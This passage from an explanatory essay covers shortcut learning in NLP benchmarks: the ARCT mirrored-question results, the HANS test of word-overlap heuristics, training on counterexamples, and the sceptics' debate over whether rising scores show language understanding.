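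Heinzerling objected to two of Niven and Kao's terms, though he thought neither objection affected the main findings. Niven and Kao called the tests on incomplete questions "probing experiments", but probing usually means training a small classifier on a network's internal representations to find out what information they contain. They also called the mirrored set "adversarial", a word researchers usually reserve for examples that mislead a model into a wrong answer. Niven and Kao applied the same change to every question rather than selecting questions based on BERT's errors, so the set is closer to a balanced version of the benchmark than to an attack on a model.

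Most of his essay was about datasets. Researchers often test whether a part of a model matters by removing it, which they call an ablation, and he proposed four similar tests for data:

- Remove part of the input, as Niven and Kao did.
- Shuffle the words or sentences. If a task requires following a sequence of steps, this should hurt.
- Give some or all of the examples random labels. A model whose score hardly changes has probably learned little about the task.
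- Replace the nouns or verbs with random ones. A score that survives this may depend on sentence length or on small words such as "not".

New datasets would spend a period in "public beta" while people ran these tests. During that time, researchers could report that a model did well on the dataset, but not that it could do the task the dataset was named after. Heinzerling also wanted them to report how often a model's answer stays the same when someone rewords the question without changing its meaning. He doubted researchers had much incentive to do such work, since in his experience reviewers welcomed models with record scores and dismissed papers that "only" introduced a dataset.

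### Whether BERT had learned nothing

Niven and Kao concluded that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension." The results on the mirrored set largely support this description of the models they trained. Understanding an argument requires at least identifying the claim it supports, and these models' answers barely depended on whether the claim was affirmed or denied.

BERT's failure to learn argument comprehension from the original training set is weak evidence about what it could learn from better examples. Each pair of warrants in that set appears with only one claim, so a model can fit the data fairly well without using the claim. The set also has only 1,210 examples, and a quarter of the runs did not learn even the easy cues.

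The obvious next step was to train on mirrored questions too. Habernal and colleagues had tried something similar in 2018, adding arguments for the opposite claims to their training data, but their models then did no better than chance. The researchers suspected that the two claims in each pair were too alike for the models to distinguish. BERT evidently could distinguish them, since Niven and Kao reported in a footnote to an updated version of their paper that it beat chance after training on the negated data. They attributed this to word patterns that linked claims to warrants and appeared in both the training and test sets. They argued that training on the original questions alone kept BERT from relying on those patterns. They gave no figures and left the details to a later paper.

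That footnote weakens the blunt conclusion. With suitable training BERT did use the claim, though it is still disputed whether it did so by reasoning or by matching words. Niven and Kao may be right about the patterns, but a mirrored test cannot settle the dispute because it only neutralises cues in the warrants.

### Later models on the mirrored questions

Some later models did much better than BERT on the mirrored set when researchers also trained them on it. In *Shortcutted Commonsense*, Branco, Branco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned five models on the revised data and averaged each model's score over five seeds. RoBERTa-large, which shares BERT's architecture, scored 81.5%, above the 79.8% that untrained people had averaged on the original questions. T5-large scored 74.3% and GPT-2 medium 54.0%. It is not clear how people would do on the mirrored questions. These could be harder, because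 an alternative stayed in the dataset even if workers found its logic only moderately convincing.

Branco and colleagues then removed parts of the input, as Heinzerling had recommended. In the run they tested, RoBERTa scored 83.1% on complete questions and 78.5% with the reason removed. With the claim removed it scored 50%, as the design guarantees. They searched for single-word cues and found none strong enough to explain the 78.5% score, so they suspected more complicated shortcuts.

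Ordinary knowledge of what supports what, rather than artifacts, could also explain the 78.5%. A person who sees only the claim "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the two warrants can easily tell which warrant supports it. If many questions are like that, a model can answer them the same way without doing the full task of connecting a reason to a claim. ARCT would then be a poor test of that ability even without artifacts.

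In the same study, software that replaced words with near-synonyms, searching for a substitution that would change the model's answer, cut RoBERTa's accuracy from 83.1% to 47.6%. Some substitutions may have changed the meaning, but a drop of 35 points suggests that the model's grasp of the arguments was fragile. On the other hand, a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on the multiple-choice dataset CommonsenseQA scored 62.7% on the mirrored ARCT questions. It had never trained on ARCT, so it could not have learned patterns peculiar to that dataset.

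Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*, had already tested models without fine-tuning. They joined each reason, warrant and claim into one passage and counted whichever version the model rated more probable as its answer. On the mirrored questions, BERT-large scored 51.7%, XLNet-large 57.0% and RoBERTa-large 59.9%. XLNet and RoBERTa were pretrained on much more text than BERT, which fits the idea that pretraining supplied some relevant knowledge, though not much. When Zhou and colleagues made small changes to questions from ARCT and two other benchmarks, the models tended to keep their old answers even when the correct answer had changed.

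Recent models do far better on the original questions. In *ArgBench*, Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026) prompted several models with the 2018 task and reported F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is close to accuracy when two answers are equally common. Llama-3.3-70b scored 0.865 from instructions alone and 0.908 with four solved examples. Choosing the answer that contains "not" barely beats guessing on that test set, and four examples are too few to teach a model the dataset's subtler cues. But Ajjour and colleagues did not use the mirrored questions, and the models may have been trained on the original ones, which have been online since 2018.

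## Word overlap in place of grammar: the HANS test

A hypothesis-only model can exploit words such as "nobody" or "sleeping", but not shortcuts that depend on comparing the hypothesis with the premise. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested for such shortcuts in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They suspected that NLI models were answering "entailment" whenever the words of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise, regardless of grammar. A model that did this would correctly answer that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but would wrongly give the same answer if the premise were "The actor was paid by the judge".

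### Three heuristics

McCoy and colleagues described three such rules, which they called heuristics:

- Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. A model using it would wrongly infer "The doctor paid the actor" from "The doctor was paid by the actor".
- Under the subsequence heuristic, a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. From "The doctor near the actor danced", a model would infer "The actor danced".
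- Under the constituent heuristic, a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it, such as a clause. From "If the artist slept, the actor ran", a model would infer "The artist slept".

The constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic, and both are special cases of lexical overlap.

The MultiNLI training data favored all three heuristics. It had 2,158 examples that supported the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 that contradicted it, so the heuristic was right in 89% of the cases where it applied. The subsequence heuristic had 1,274 supporting examples and 72 counterexamples, and the constituent heuristic had 1,004 and 58, so each was right about 95% of the time.

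Even the 261 counterexamples did little to push a model toward learning grammar. In 133 of them, the premise contained a negation and the hypothesis did not, as with "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these with another shortcut: answering "contradiction" whenever only the premise has a negation. That leaves 128 counterexamples in a training set of almost 393,000 pairs.

The imbalance probably arose because crowd workers often reused the premise's words when writing entailed hypotheses, a habit Gururangan and colleagues had found in SNLI. McCoy and colleagues expected any NLI dataset written by crowd workers to encourage the three heuristics.

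### How the test works

HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) is a counterexample test set, built around cases where a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. For each of the three heuristics, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where the heuristic is right and five where it is wrong. They generated 1,000 examples from each of the 30 templates. One template pairs premises such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" with hypotheses such as "The actor ran". To test the heuristics separately, they made sure that the examples for a broader heuristic did not also fit a narrower one.

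The researchers controlled for two other explanations of a model's answers. A model could reject "The book read the student" without looking at the premise, because books cannot read, so they chose nouns that were plausible with the verbs. A model might also miss that "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer" if it had only seen "believed" followed by a noun. They therefore used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training set in each construction they needed.

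HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so chance accuracy is 50%. A model that always followed a heuristic would also score 50% overall, because it would get all of the supporting examples right and all of the counterexamples wrong. The two halves therefore need separate scores.

### Results for four models

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI. DA (Decomposable Attention) ignores word order, ESIM reads the words in sequence, and SPINN combines words into phrases according to a grammatical analysis of the sentence. The fourth was the smaller version of BERT.

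| Model | MultiNLI | Overlap, heuristic right | Subsequence, heuristic right | Constituent, heuristic right | Overlap, heuristic wrong | Subsequence, heuristic wrong | Constituent, heuristic wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% | 96% | 93% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

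All four models had nearly perfect scores where the heuristics gave the right answer, but nine of the twelve scores were under 10% where the heuristics were wrong. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, so these results suggest a systematic bias toward answering "entailment".

BERT scored 0% on subject-object swaps, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" followed by "The artist mentioned the senators". Its best result on the overlap counterexamples was 39%, for conjunctions such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" followed by "The presidents saw the tourists". But BERT barely distinguished these false inferences from valid inferences from conjunctions, answering "entailment" for 61% of the false ones and 77% of the valid ones.

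BERT's results for conditional sentences were just as uneven. Given premises like "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor", it correctly labelled "The senators ran" as not entailed about half the time. The main clause of such a sentence is not entailed either, but BERT always labelled it as entailed, as with "The doctors resigned" after "Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned".

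### Whether the test was fair

Some HANS sentences also mislead people. McCoy and colleagues tested crowd workers, who averaged 76%, and three linguists unfamiliar with the project, who averaged 97%. The 76% may overstate how well crowd workers do, because it covers only the 95 who answered all ten simple control questions correctly. The researchers excluded the other 105. In an earlier study, workers from the same marketplace scored 92% on MultiNLI.

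Psychologists already knew that certain sentences cause lasting misreadings. After reading "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", some people say that Jerry played the violin. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports few-shot results on HANS for a much larger model and notes that the cases the model did worst on often confuse people too. For example, "The professors heard the artist performed" does not entail "The professors heard the artist". Low scores on such examples are therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability people have.

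That does not excuse the failures on subject-object swaps, which require only a basic grasp of who did what. Unlike BERT, the crowd workers were about equally accurate whether the right answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%). BERT averaged 97% when it was entailment and 12% when it was not.

Another objection is that the models had learned three labels, whereas McCoy and colleagues counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment. They did so because it was often unclear which of the two applied. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may also have helped the judge, but the sentence suggests otherwise. Merging the labels could have been unfair to a model that gave entailment a probability of 40% and each of the others 30%, since its top answer would be entailment even though non-entailment totalled 60%. In practice the models almost always gave more than half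 of the probability to one label, and adding up the two non-entailment probabilities made little difference. Merging the labels before training didn't improve the results either, and BERT's score on the overlap counterexamples fell to 4%.

The most serious objection to HANS is that its templates are artificial. Few people write sentences like "The lawyer by the actor ran", and a model might fail on them because they are odd. In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) took sentence pairs that people had written for SNLI and sorted them by the share of the hypothesis's words that also appeared in the premise. On pairs with full overlap, such as "The young lady is giving the old man a hug" and "The young man is giving the old man a hug", BERT models trained on MultiNLI were right 99.7% of the time when the premise entailed the hypothesis but only 13.3% of the time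 when it did not, so the bias was not a product of the templates.

The same experiment showed that the bias was narrow. When at least 80% of the hypothesis's words, but not all of them, appeared in the premise, BERT scored 92.9% on entailed pairs and 83.0% on the others. One new word was often enough to stop it from predicting entailment. When the overlap was above zero but below 20%, BERT was biased against entailment and labelled only 55.5% of the entailed pairs correctly. HANS covers only full overlap, so a model could improve on HANS and still rely on word matching elsewhere.

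Researchers have continued to use HANS. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) used it to test a seven-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on MultiNLI. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) found that larger models generally did better on it with few-shot prompting.

### Whether the data or the model was at fault

The HANS results had two possible explanations. The models might have been unable to represent the grammar the test requires, in which case they needed a different design. Or they might have been able to represent it but never learned to use it, because word matching already worked well on MultiNLI. In that case, better training data could solve the problem.

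SPINN did somewhat better than DA and ESIM on the subsequence and constituent counterexamples, although all three were trained on MultiNLI. The difference suggested that MultiNLI contained at least some evidence against the heuristics, and that a model with grammatical structure built in could make more use of it.

For BERT, most of the evidence pointed to the data. In *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, Goldberg (2019) had tested whether the pretrained model, without fine-tuning, made verbs agree with their subjects. He hid the verb in sentences like "the game that the guard hates is bad" and checked whether BERT rated "is" above "are". In sentences from Wikipedia, BERT chose the right form 96 to 97% of the time, even with up to four nouns of the opposite number between the subject and the verb. To check that BERT was not just relying on which words usually occur together, Goldberg also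 used grammatical nonsense sentences with random content words. The smaller BERT scored 83% on these and the larger one 80%.

A model that makes verbs agree with their subjects must have some ability to tell subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues thought it unlikely that fine-tuning on MultiNLI, which is much smaller than BERT's pretraining data, had removed this ability. They concluded that BERT probably had the information it needed to handle subject-object swaps, but had not learned from MultiNLI how that information mattered for inference.

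Later work weakened the evidence for that grammatical ability. *Does BERT really agree?* (Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau, 2022) also used nonsense sentences and found that BERT handled simple structures well but failed when even one distracting noun was present. Some of its success on ordinary sentences may have come from familiar word combinations rather than grammar.

Rajaee and colleagues tested the pretrained BERT for the overlap bias before fine-tuning by turning NLI questions into fill-in-the-blank sentences, and found no bias towards either label. The bias towards entailment appeared after only a few training examples, and balancing those examples by word overlap partly prevented it. The lack of bias before fine-tuning is weak evidence on its own, because a model that has not learned the task may have no consistent way of answering. The effect of balancing the examples is better evidence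 that the training data contributed to the bias.

### Training on counterexamples

To test the role of the training data directly, McCoy and colleagues also added 30,000 examples to MultiNLI's training set, making it about 8% larger. They generated the examples from the same 30 templates as HANS but included none of its actual sentences. BERT and ESIM then scored 99 to 100% on every part of HANS, so they had been capable of learning these patterns all along. Their MultiNLI scores also rose slightly. DA still scored only 26% on the overlap counterexamples because its design ignores word order, so it cannot distinguish "The doctor saw the lawyer" from "The lawyer saw the doctor".

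They could have done so by memorising the templates. To check, the researchers left some templates out of the added training data and tested the models on those. The table gives BERT's results for seven kinds of example.

| Kind of example left out | Correct answer | Trained on MultiNLI only | With the other templates added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | Non-entailment | 0% | 100% |
| Relative clause on the subject | Non-entailment | 1% | 93% |
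| Clause after a verb such as "said" | Non-entailment | 22% | 98% |
| Sentence opening with "probably" or similar | Non-entailment | 8% | 84% |
| Conjunction, false inference | Non-entailment | 39% | 8% |
| Passive, valid inference | Entailment | 100% | 0% |
| Clause after "because" or similar | Entailment | 100% | 3% |

BERT had learned something more general than the individual templates, since it could now reject subject-object swaps without having trained on any from HANS. But it had also picked up new shortcuts from accidental patterns in the added data. When the researchers left out the valid inferences from passives, many invalid ones remained, and BERT seems to have learned that a passive premise means non-entailment.

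McCoy and colleagues also used an outside test set of comparisons, which HANS does not contain. In each pair, the hypothesis swaps the two things compared. For example, "X is not more nasty than Y" does not entail "Y is not more nasty than X". The added training raised BERT's accuracy on pairs where the hypothesis does not follow from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. The researchers suspected that long sentences improved less because most HANS sentences are short.

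This experiment could not fully separate the two explanations, because 30,000 added examples might have taught BERT the grammar from scratch. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) tried to separate them using far fewer examples. Under the missed connection hypothesis, BERT already represented grammar but did not use it for inference, so a few examples of one construction should help with others too. Under the representational inadequacy hypothesis, BERT lacked the grammatical information and would need many examples of each construction.

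They made their examples from MultiNLI's own sentences by swapping subject and object. For example, they paired the premise "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with the hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", which the premise does not entail. Adding 405 such pairs, about 0.1% of the training set, raised BERT's average accuracy on HANS's overlap counterexamples from 28% to 71%. With 1,215 pairs it reached 73%, while accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 84%. Adding pairs with randomly shuffled words and random labels did not help, so the improvement depended on grammatical examples.

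The largest set of swaps also improved accuracy on constructions it did not contain. Accuracy on counterexamples with relative clauses rose from 33% to 83%, and on those with prepositional phrases, such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", from 41% to 89%. This is good evidence that BERT already represented some of the relevant grammar. Accuracy on passives, however, rose only from 1% to 13%, and Min and colleagues thought that BERT might lack the necessary representation for them.

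Some of the gain came from BERT answering "non-entailment" more often, but it also became better at telling valid inferences from false ones on the overlap examples. Before the change, it answered "entailment" for 96% of the valid inferences and 72% of the false ones, and afterwards for 77% and 27%. It barely improved on the subsequence examples, where those figures went from 99% and 95% to 85% and 77%. Its overall HANS score rose only from 57% to 62%. Showing BERT one construction had fixed much of the problem with swapped words, but most of the problem with subsequences and clauses remained.

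### One hundred runs of the same model

The original HANS results came from a single BERT model. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. The runs used the same pretrained weights and training data and differed only in their random seeds.

All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI's development questions. They all answered the same 66% of the questions correctly and another 5% incorrectly. The MultiNLI scores did not reveal how much the runs differed on HANS, where accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on subject-object swaps, with an average of 19%, and from 4% to 76% on counterexamples with prepositional phrases.

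The 0% in the first HANS paper was therefore unusually low for BERT but not misleading overall, because the average run still scored far below chance on swaps and the best run scored only modestly above it. No run scored more than 4% on passives.

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, traced much of the instability to the templates. They split the variance of a model's accuracy across runs into two parts:

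$$\text{Var}(\text{Acc}) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i}\text{Var}(C_i) + \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i<j}\text{Cov}(C_i, C_j)$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, and $C_i$ is 1 if a run answers question $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise. The first part is the variation that would remain if the answers changed independently. The second comes from answers that change together, as when one run gets most examples of a template right and another gets most of them wrong.

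BERT's accuracy on HANS had a standard deviation of 1.51 percentage points across runs, compared with the 0.10 expected if its answers had been independent. By that measure, HANS's 30,000 examples give about as much information about a model's overall accuracy as 130 independent questions. On MultiNLI the two figures were close, at 0.24 and 0.18. Zhou and colleagues still considered template-based tests useful, but they asked researchers to report several runs and to build tests with more varied sentences.

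Correlated questions explain why small differences between runs have large effects on HANS scores, but the runs had also learned different rules. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) took pairs of the 100 models and gradually changed the weights of one into those of the other, measuring the loss on MultiNLI along the way. The loss stayed low between models that behaved alike on HANS's overlap examples and rose between models that behaved differently. The models fell into two groups. The smaller group tended to treat sentences as unordered sets of words. The larger group was more sensitive to grammar but tended to rely on the constituent heuristic, so a good score on the overlap counterexamples did not mean that a model avoided shortcuts.

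These results make it harder to blame either the data or the model alone, because training the same pretrained model on the same data could produce quite different rules, depending on chance. McCoy, Min and Linzen suggested that BERT was about equally likely to learn any of several rules from MultiNLI, and that models with a stronger built-in preference for grammatical rules, or training sets that cover more constructions, could make the outcome more consistent.

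Word matching may also be part of how BERT learns the better rules. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) removed parts of a BERT model fine-tuned on MultiNLI to see which ones it needed. With about 70% of the removable parts gone, the model still scored roughly 75% on MultiNLI but failed almost all of the HANS counterexamples they examined. Every version retained the same nine attention heads, components that control which words the model combines information from. Four of the nine linked words that appeared in both sentences. These heads were in place before the model began to improve on HANS, and later heads built on their output. Removing the nine heads from the full model sharply reduced its accuracy on the counterexamples.

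## The view that rising scores did not show understanding

From 2019 onwards, several linguists, cognitive scientists and AI researchers used results like these to argue that rising benchmark scores were no evidence of progress towards understanding language. None of them set out the whole argument, but their statements fit together as follows:

1. Models reached high scores through shortcuts. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, called the apparent ability to reason "sometimes a mirage built on leveraging artifacts in the training data".
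2. Stronger learners find subtler shortcuts. Niven and Kao, who thought BERT had moved beyond the word "not" to less obvious cues, warned that "as our learners get stronger, controlling for spurious statistics becomes more important".
3. A higher score from a larger model is therefore no evidence that it has the intended ability. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, thought that for very large models any test might contain "complex statistical correlations that enable near-perfect performance without humanlike understanding".
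4. Extrapolating scores to even larger models therefore predicts little about understanding. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay for the magazine Nautilus, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that the measures that had improved with scale "have not captured what we desperately need to improve: genuine comprehension".

The argument concludes only that the scores do not prove competence. People often confused this conclusion with two stronger claims: that the models have no competence, and that more scale will not bring it. BERT's near-human score on the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, for example, did not prove that it could follow an argument. Its score fell to chance on the mirrored questions, which was evidence that it could not, but neither result settled what a better-trained model could do.

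### Bender and Koller on form and meaning

Bender and Koller made the most sweeping claim, that a model trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning even in principle. By "form" they meant anything observable about language, such as marks on a page. They defined meaning as a relation between form and something outside language:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Here $E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ the set of communicative intents, the things people use expressions to convey. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. A language model's training data contain expressions but no intents, so Bender and Koller argued that the model cannot learn the relation from any amount of text.

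Bender and Koller illustrated this with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus that is very good at spotting statistical patterns taps the cable and learns to predict one speaker's replies. It then cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place. It can manage small talk, and when the other speaker describes a catapult for coconuts, it gets by with "Cool idea, great job!" But when she asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, it can't help, because it has never connected the words to any objects. GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, produced "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear question.

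Bender and Koller's second example was a model trained only on Java source code, without any program output. They argued that it would not know how to run a program. Colleagues objected that public code often includes unit tests, which list inputs with their expected outputs. Bender and Koller accepted that these tests could supply part of the missing information to a learner able to recognise them, but said that such a learner would then have more than form to learn from.

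They cited the argument-task result and HANS as a warning against reading too much into scores. Their theoretical argument neither depends on these findings nor gains support from them. They exempted models that also train on labelled comprehension or inference data, because the labels specify how pieces of text are related in meaning. Their argument about form therefore does not cover the fine-tuned BERT models that failed on the mirrored questions and on HANS. Those failures concern what the models learned from their particular labels.

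Bender and Koller's position was slightly milder than *Understanding Understanding* (2024) suggests when it calls them "completely dismissive" of the idea that language models understand anything. They wrote that BERT had "probably learned something about meaning", in the sense that patterns in text are a useful but incomplete reflection of meaning. The field was almost evenly divided on their main premise. Mitchell and Krakauer report a 2022 survey in which 51% of 480 NLP researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense".

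### Linzen on tests that reward huge training sets

Tal Linzen, who helped create HANS, made a narrower complaint in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (Linzen, 2020). He thought the leaderboards could not show whether NLP was getting closer to models that learn language as efficiently as people and apply it as consistently.

Linzen's main example was T5, a Google model that averaged 88.9% on SuperGLUE, just below the human baseline of 89.8%. BERT had scored more than 20 points lower months earlier. The two models had similar designs and training objectives, and Linzen attributed the jump mainly to scale. He estimated that BERT had trained on 3.3 billion words and T5 on about 130 billion, while a person encounters fewer than 100 million before adulthood. Because SuperGLUE scores did not account for the amount of pretraining data, a model that learned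 well from tens of millions of words would have looked like a failure next to T5.

Linzen also objected to drawing the training and test questions from the same dataset, because this rewards models for learning the dataset's accidental patterns and makes the comparison with humans unfair. Before the test, a model may see hundreds of thousands of examples of the annotators' work, while people rely on their general knowledge of the language.

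Linzen accepted that BERT could learn to use grammar for inference when the training data gave it a strong enough signal, and he did not predict that scale would fail. His standard differed from the other sceptics' because a model could master inference completely and still fall short of his goal if it needed 130 billion words to do so. He wanted benchmarks that limited pretraining data and gave models little instruction in each task. GPT-3, which came out in the same month, suited the second aim but not the first.

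### Marcus and Davis on GPT-3

Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, tested GPT-3 by writing the openings of short everyday stories and looking at how it continued them, rather than relying on benchmarks. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague ran the tests. They described the work in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), an article for MIT Technology Review, and published the results of 157 tests separately in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020).

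In one story, someone with a bad cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, sniffs it, smells nothing and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, GPT-3 had a lawyer with stained trousers go to court in a bathing suit. Marcus had reported the same kinds of error in GPT-2, and he and his co-author wrote that a hundred times more data had "helped, but only a bit". They concluded that more data makes a model more fluent but not trustworthy.

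They expected defenders to reply that GPT-3 often succeeds when someone rewords the question. When they themselves reworded the juice story as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures, GPT-3 correctly chose "safe". They answered that a user cannot know in advance which wording will work.

The two sides used different standards. If a model answers a question correctly but gets it wrong when it is reworded, the model seems to have some relevant information but does not use it reliably. Marcus and Davis had good evidence that GPT-3 was unreliable, but much less for their claim that it learned correlations between words "and nothing more", which is about how the model works inside. They also prompted GPT-3 to continue a text, not to give a correct answer, and stories about poisoning often begin with someone sniffing a drink for danger. The article's six main examples were meant to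 illustrate failures, so they cannot be used to estimate how often GPT-3 failed.

Well-known failures also lose their value as tests. In March 2022 another sceptic retried some of his own questions and some of Marcus and Davis's, and reported the results in *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022). GPT-3 had earlier invented explanations for a meaningless correlation involving Donald Trump's tweets, but this time it always answered that there was no known reason. The model might have improved generally, or someone might have corrected its answers to that kind of question.

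In his *Nautilus* essay the same month, Marcus pointed out that the scaling laws described how well models predicted words, and that they were observed patterns that might not continue. He also cited research in which models larger than GPT-3 had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. These were test results too, but a sceptic can, without contradiction, take low scores more seriously than high ones if shortcuts mostly push scores up.

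Marcus thought neural networks needed to be combined with symbol manipulation, the explicit rules and variables of ordinary software. His main evidence was a 2021 competition to play NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time. A purely symbolic program beat the best neural networks by three to one. The result showed a limitation of the game-playing networks of the time, but it is weak evidence about what larger language models could learn.

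### Mitchell on a test that researchers repaired

In *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?*, a 2021 column for Quanta Magazine, the Santa Fe Institute computer scientist Melanie Mitchell described how one test had failed twice. The test used Winograd schemas, pairs of sentences in which a small change alters what a word refers to. In "I poured water from the bottle into the cup until it was full", "it" refers to the cup. If "full" is changed to "empty", "it" refers to the bottle.

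The best program in the 2016 Winograd Schema Challenge competition got 58% right. By late 2021, models scored about 97% on the SuperGLUE version, roughly the same as people. But some of the questions allowed shortcuts. For example, a model could work out whether a sports car or a mail truck was "going faster" simply from how often sports cars and speed appear together in text.

Researchers then built WinoGrande, a set of 44,000 sentences, and used a simple AI method to filter out the ones that were too easy. Scores fell sharply, then rose to nearly 90% as models grew, compared with 94% for people. Mitchell still doubted that the models understood, because the filter might have missed shortcuts that only a huge network could find. The filter had also removed some sentences without removing the sentences paired with them. When other researchers kept only complete pairs and required both answers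 to be right, the models did much worse than people.

Besides pointing to shortcuts, she argued that "a machine exposed only to language cannot gain such an understanding", because people rarely write down basic facts about the world, such as that vehicles are objects with drivers who have plans of their own. This claim is close to Bender and Koller's premise, and the history of Winograd schemas does not establish it.

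The table shows which of the three claims each author made.

| | The scores do not prove competence | The models lack competence | More scale will not bring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niven and Kao | Yes | Yes, for BERT on the argument task | No claim |
| Bender and Koller | Yes | Yes, for models trained only on text | Yes, if the extra data is only text |
| Linzen | Yes | Only in part | Left open |
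| Marcus and Davis | Not their subject | Yes, for GPT-3 | Yes, for more data of the same kind |
| Marcus in Nautilus | Yes | Yes | Yes, without symbol manipulation |
| Mitchell in Quanta Magazine | Yes | Probably | Yes, for language alone |
| Mitchell and Krakauer | Yes | Yes, in the humanlike sense | Left open |

### How far the artifact findings support the argument

Researchers had shown that models used shortcuts on several benchmarks, but not that shortcuts fully explained every score. On SNLI, for example, models often correctly changed their answers when someone edited the premise.

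The idea that stronger learners find subtler shortcuts has less support. Niven and Kao inferred it from three models on one small dataset. It is plausible, but a stronger learner may also be better at finding the intended rule. RoBERTa's later success on the mirrored questions is some evidence of that, although near-synonyms could still cause it to make mistakes.

Even if both points are true, it does not follow that a higher score is no evidence at all. How much a score should change someone's mind depends on how much likelier it is from a model with the ability than from one without it:

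$$\frac{P(\text{score} \mid \text{ability})}{P(\text{score} \mid \text{no ability})}$$

Suppose that 90% of models with an ability would score above 85% on some test, and that shortcuts would let 60% of models without it do the same. A model with the ability is then 1.5 times as likely to score that high, so a high score should raise a 50% estimate that a model has the ability to 60%. If a better test cut the 60% to 5%, the model with the ability would be 18 times as likely to score that high, and the estimate would rise to about 95%. A score provides no evidence of the ability only when the two probabilities are equal, which was roughly the case for BERT on the original argument task. Larger models may be better at exploiting shortcuts and also more likely to have the ability. The artifact findings alone do not show which effect is greater.

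The same applies to extrapolation. A rising trend on a test with known shortcuts predicts little about understanding, but a similar trend on tests that block those shortcuts would be more informative. Mitchell and Krakauer suggested that every test might contain hidden correlations, which would rule out such evidence but also make the argument almost impossible to refute. They recognised this difficulty, and asked whether it would still make sense to call correlations "spurious" if they eventually produced abilities equivalent to human understanding.

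The stronger claims, that a model lacks an ability and that scale will never supply it, need further support. The first requires tests where shortcuts fail, and researchers had such tests only for a few abilities and models. The second requires a premise about learning, such as that meaning cannot be learned from the form of language alone or that reasoning requires built-in symbols.

### What the sceptics said in 2025 and 2026

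In a 2024 review of his essay, Marcus granted that scaling had "undeniably helped". But in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) said that pure scaling had failed to produce artificial general intelligence. He accepted that giving models more computing time to reason would help for a while on some problems, but noted that developers had mostly demonstrated this on mathematics and coding, where they can generate large amounts of verified training data. He thought AI companies were making only "mild improvements", which was far too pessimistic, as AI systems have since won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solved open research problems. But those systems had extra training in reasoning, so their success does not show that more text and more parameters would have been enough.

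In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) maintains that chatbots are "only manipulating linguistic form". She argues that developers' claims of broad capabilities are unsupported because they rest on finite benchmarks, without a theory of how the systems beat chance. She also criticises the use of SuperGLUE as a stand-in for general ability, though in 2020 she and Koller called it a good step towards testing models across tasks. Her description of chatbots is harder to defend now that many models also learn from images and human feedback. In 2020 she and Koller accepted that a model could learn meaning from such data, to the extent that the data reflected what speakers intended.

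Mitchell's position has changed more. In *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), an interview for Quanta Magazine, she said she "never would've dreamed" that training on huge amounts of human language and images could achieve so much. When her interviewer brought up an AI system's solution to Paul Erdős's unit distance problem, she agreed that its unexpected combination of two areas of mathematics was creative. Annotation artifacts cannot explain such a result, because there was no known answer for a model to guess from accidental cues. Mitchell questioned how far the result would carry over to other fields, and compared it to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov.

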